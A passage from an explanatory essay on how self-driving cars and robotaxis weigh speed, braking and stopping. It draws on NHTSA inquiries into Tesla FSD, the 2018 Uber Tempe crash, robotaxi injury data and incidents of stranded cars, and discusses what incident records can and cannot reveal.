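In its report, Tesla promised an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers" in the four situations. The remedy is hard to assess because Tesla didn't specify whether it capped the offset, removed it, or left it alone and made the car respond sooner to new signs. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

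### Speed profiles and the current inquiries

In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving style called "Mad Max". SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes the release notes, which promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than an existing style called "Hurry". This comparison gives no top speed or minimum gap, so neither the driver nor anyone outside the car can tell from it which limits stay fixed.

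Some drivers reported on social media that cars in Tesla's "Mad Max" driver assistance mode could exceed posted speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information. The agency also said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025).

| Setting | What it permitted | What changed |
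|---|---|---|
| Rolling stop (from October 2020) | Passing all-way stop signs at up to 9 km/h without stopping, under set conditions | Tesla disabled it, starting in early 2022 |
| Speed offset (2023 recall) | A speed above the posted limit, adjusted by the driver | Tesla updated how the car handles changes of limit, but its recall report gives no details |
| "Mad Max" (from October 2025) | Higher speeds and more lane changes than "Hurry" | NHTSA asked Tesla for information |

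NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation into FSD on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. The most common reports were of cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. By 3 December, when the agency sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it had 80 complaints and reports. Neither document mentions speed profiles, although the first allows the agency to consider other kinds of violation. The investigation has therefore so far produced no evidence that a driving style caused any of these incidents.

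Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 February for some of them, and in March NHTSA (2026) gave it until 13 April for others. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency and Tesla had met several times about the violations. A separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, was further along. In March, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a potential recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

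The agency's point about the person behind the wheel doesn't apply to a robotaxi. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the evidence consists of three social media videos and, by NHTSA's count, four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to begin a formal investigation.

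Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, an article on a Swedish news site, reports that Tesla, which is seeking approval in the European Union, has promised that its cars won't drive more than 10% over the speed limit. A driver's preference for speed would then count only up to a threshold, as in the ranked rules described earlier, though that threshold would still be above the legal limit.

### Braking too late and braking for nothing

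Designers also make trade-offs on passengers' behalf, for example when they decide how likely a hazard must be before the software brakes. A 2018 crash shows the risk of trying to avoid false alarms.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path reliably.

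The software driving Uber's test Volvo detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back braking for one second, which left 0.2 seconds. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test software was driving.

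The car was travelling at about 69 kilometres per hour and covered roughly 19 metres during that second. Immediate braking would probably not have stopped it in time, because a hard stop at 7 m/s² from that speed takes about 26 metres and the car had about 22 metres left. But the car would have hit her at roughly 27 kilometres per hour instead of 63, with about a fifth of the energy. This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, while real brakes take some time to do so.

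The delay was one of several failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber later removed the delay.

Braking at every suspected hazard can injure people too. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a TechCrunch report from September 2026, based on data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Dozens of test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, were hurt in 2025. Drivers suffered sprains and whiplash when cars made mistakes, most commonly braking suddenly, often for debris that wasn't there.

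TechCrunch noted that the data are incomplete, largely because employers have to report only some injuries. Test drivers also ride in cars whose software is still in development, so even a complete count wouldn't measure the risk to an ordinary passenger.

Engadget cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's robotaxis had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. A count of crashes doesn't include injuries that happen without a collision, such as a neck strain when the car stops hard. A planner that minimises expected harm should include these injuries too.

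A simple calculation shows how passengers' satisfaction can affect emergency braking. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm, that braking always prevents the collision, and that a needless hard stop does 1 unit of harm on average, mostly through a small chance of whiplash or of being hit from behind. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, braking causes less expected harm than not braking when 1,000*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds about 1 in 1,000. When *p* is at that threshold, the car would brake needlessly about 1,000 times for every pedestrian it saved.

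Passengers would hate that car. If the designer counts their annoyance as a further 49 units per false alarm, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or nearly 5%, and the car would drive on towards a shape that had a 3% chance of being a person. Better sensors reduce the conflict because fewer hazards fall into the uncertain range. Gentle braking while the software checks also helps, because it does little harm if the alarm is false and shortens the stopping distance somewhat if it is real.

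### When the car stays still

In autumn 2024, a woman riding alone in a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco filmed two men who stood in front of the car and asked for her phone number. The car didn't move while they stood there. News outlets covered the video widely. A human driver might have reversed, edged around the men or sounded the horn, but the passenger could do none of these. Any driverless car could have the same problem.

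The car was right not to drive at the men. A rule against hitting people should rank above a passenger's request to leave, even when the people in the way are behaving badly. But if the car treats stopping as its only alternative, anyone who steps in front of it can hold its passengers there.

A planner that minimises expected harm could make the same mistake if it counts only injuries caused by traffic. It would then treat waiting as harmless, even though somebody outside may be a danger to the passenger. To compare waiting with leaving, the software would need to estimate that danger, and camera images may not distinguish a threatening man from one who is crossing slowly. A passenger could report the threat, but passengers in a hurry might also report threats that don't exist. One safe response is to allow the vehicle more options after such a report, such as reversing or taking another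 route, without relaxing the limits that protect people outside.

The controls available to passengers don't obviously help when someone is threatening them. Engadget describes a "Pull Over" command in Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis, which ends the ride at a safe stopping place. This suits a passenger who thinks the car is malfunctioning, but a passenger who is being threatened usually needs the car to keep going.

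Remote staff are better placed to judge, but operators have mostly dealt with stationary cars whose passengers were asleep, not threatened. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* reports 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Austin in Waymo's first nine months there. A remote assistant tries to wake the passenger through the car's speakers, checks the interior cameras and, if nobody responds, often has to call 911. About 3% of these calls ended with a trip to hospital. Stopping and calling for help is a sensible default when a passenger is asleep, but a threatened passenger would have to wait in the stopped car for the police.

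Robotaxi companies publish no statistics on sleeping passengers or emergencies during rides, according to the Los Angeles Times. Without those figures, the video from San Francisco can't show how common such incidents are.

Stopping can also affect people who aren't involved in the ride, and a stop that is reasonable for one car can be a hazard when a whole fleet stops at once. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo's cars stuck in the streets. People had to move more than 60 of them, some of which were blocking emergency crews. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road.

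### What an incident record leaves out

One confirmed incident proves that a failure can happen. The Z20 crash showed that a voice command could turn off a moving car's headlights. Incident records are therefore valuable for finding missing constraints, because a designer can add a check without knowing how often cars will need it.

To calculate a failure rate, an investigator also needs to know how far the cars drove. NHTSA's 80 complaints and reports about FSD would mean one per 12.5 million miles if Tesla's customers had driven a billion miles with the system on, but one per 1.25 million if they had driven 100 million. The agency asked Tesla for the real mileage, broken down by whether FSD was engaged.

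The count of incidents is uncertain too. Some of the 80 may not be violations, and many drivers who take over in time never complain. Tesla searched its own records for words that might describe a traffic violation, and in January 2026 it still had 8,313 results to check by hand. It warned that the search returned many unrelated items, so that figure isn't a count of extra cases. Publicity also encourages people to report incidents, which may partly explain why the total rose from 58 to 80 in two months.

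Even the size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet is unclear. NHTSA estimates about 1,000 vehicles, but in June 2026, volunteers who track the cars had counted only a few dozen in service. Tesla has added cars since then, but Lambert suspects the agency's figure includes registered vehicles that aren't yet carrying passengers. Four incidents would be far more worrying in a fleet of 50 than in one of 1,000.

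Incident records also rarely show what the software was designed to do. Suppose a robotaxi passes a school at 15 kilometres per hour over the limit. It may be designed to obey the limit, but its cameras missed the sign. Its settings may allow it to exceed the limit by a fixed amount. Or its planner may weigh speeding against delay, and the time saved outweighed the penalty for speeding. All three cases would look the same on video. The first needs better perception, the second needs a smaller allowance, and the third needs a constraint that rules out speeding however much time it would save.

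The pattern of incidents sometimes hints at their cause. Several of the red-light reports about FSD came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. The repeated failures make it more likely that the software misread the junction than that the drivers had all chosen an impatient driving style. This is still an inference from the cars' locations rather than from their planners' calculations.

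NHTSA's information request would provide more detail on the FSD crashes. It asks Tesla for a timeline of each one, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the traffic signals the software perceived and the manoeuvres it planned. That should show whether the software misidentified a red light as green or identified it correctly and the car went through anyway. The request doesn't specifically ask which other manoeuvres the planner rejected or how it scored them, and an end-to-end system may not have such scores.

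An investigator with access to the software could replay a recorded scene and change only the driving style. If the car ran the red light under "Mad Max" but stopped under a gentler style, the user's setting would account for the difference. None of the incidents described here is known to have involved occupants who wanted different things, so road records can't yet show how a car behaves when they do. Investigators could test that too by adding a second passenger's requests to the replay.
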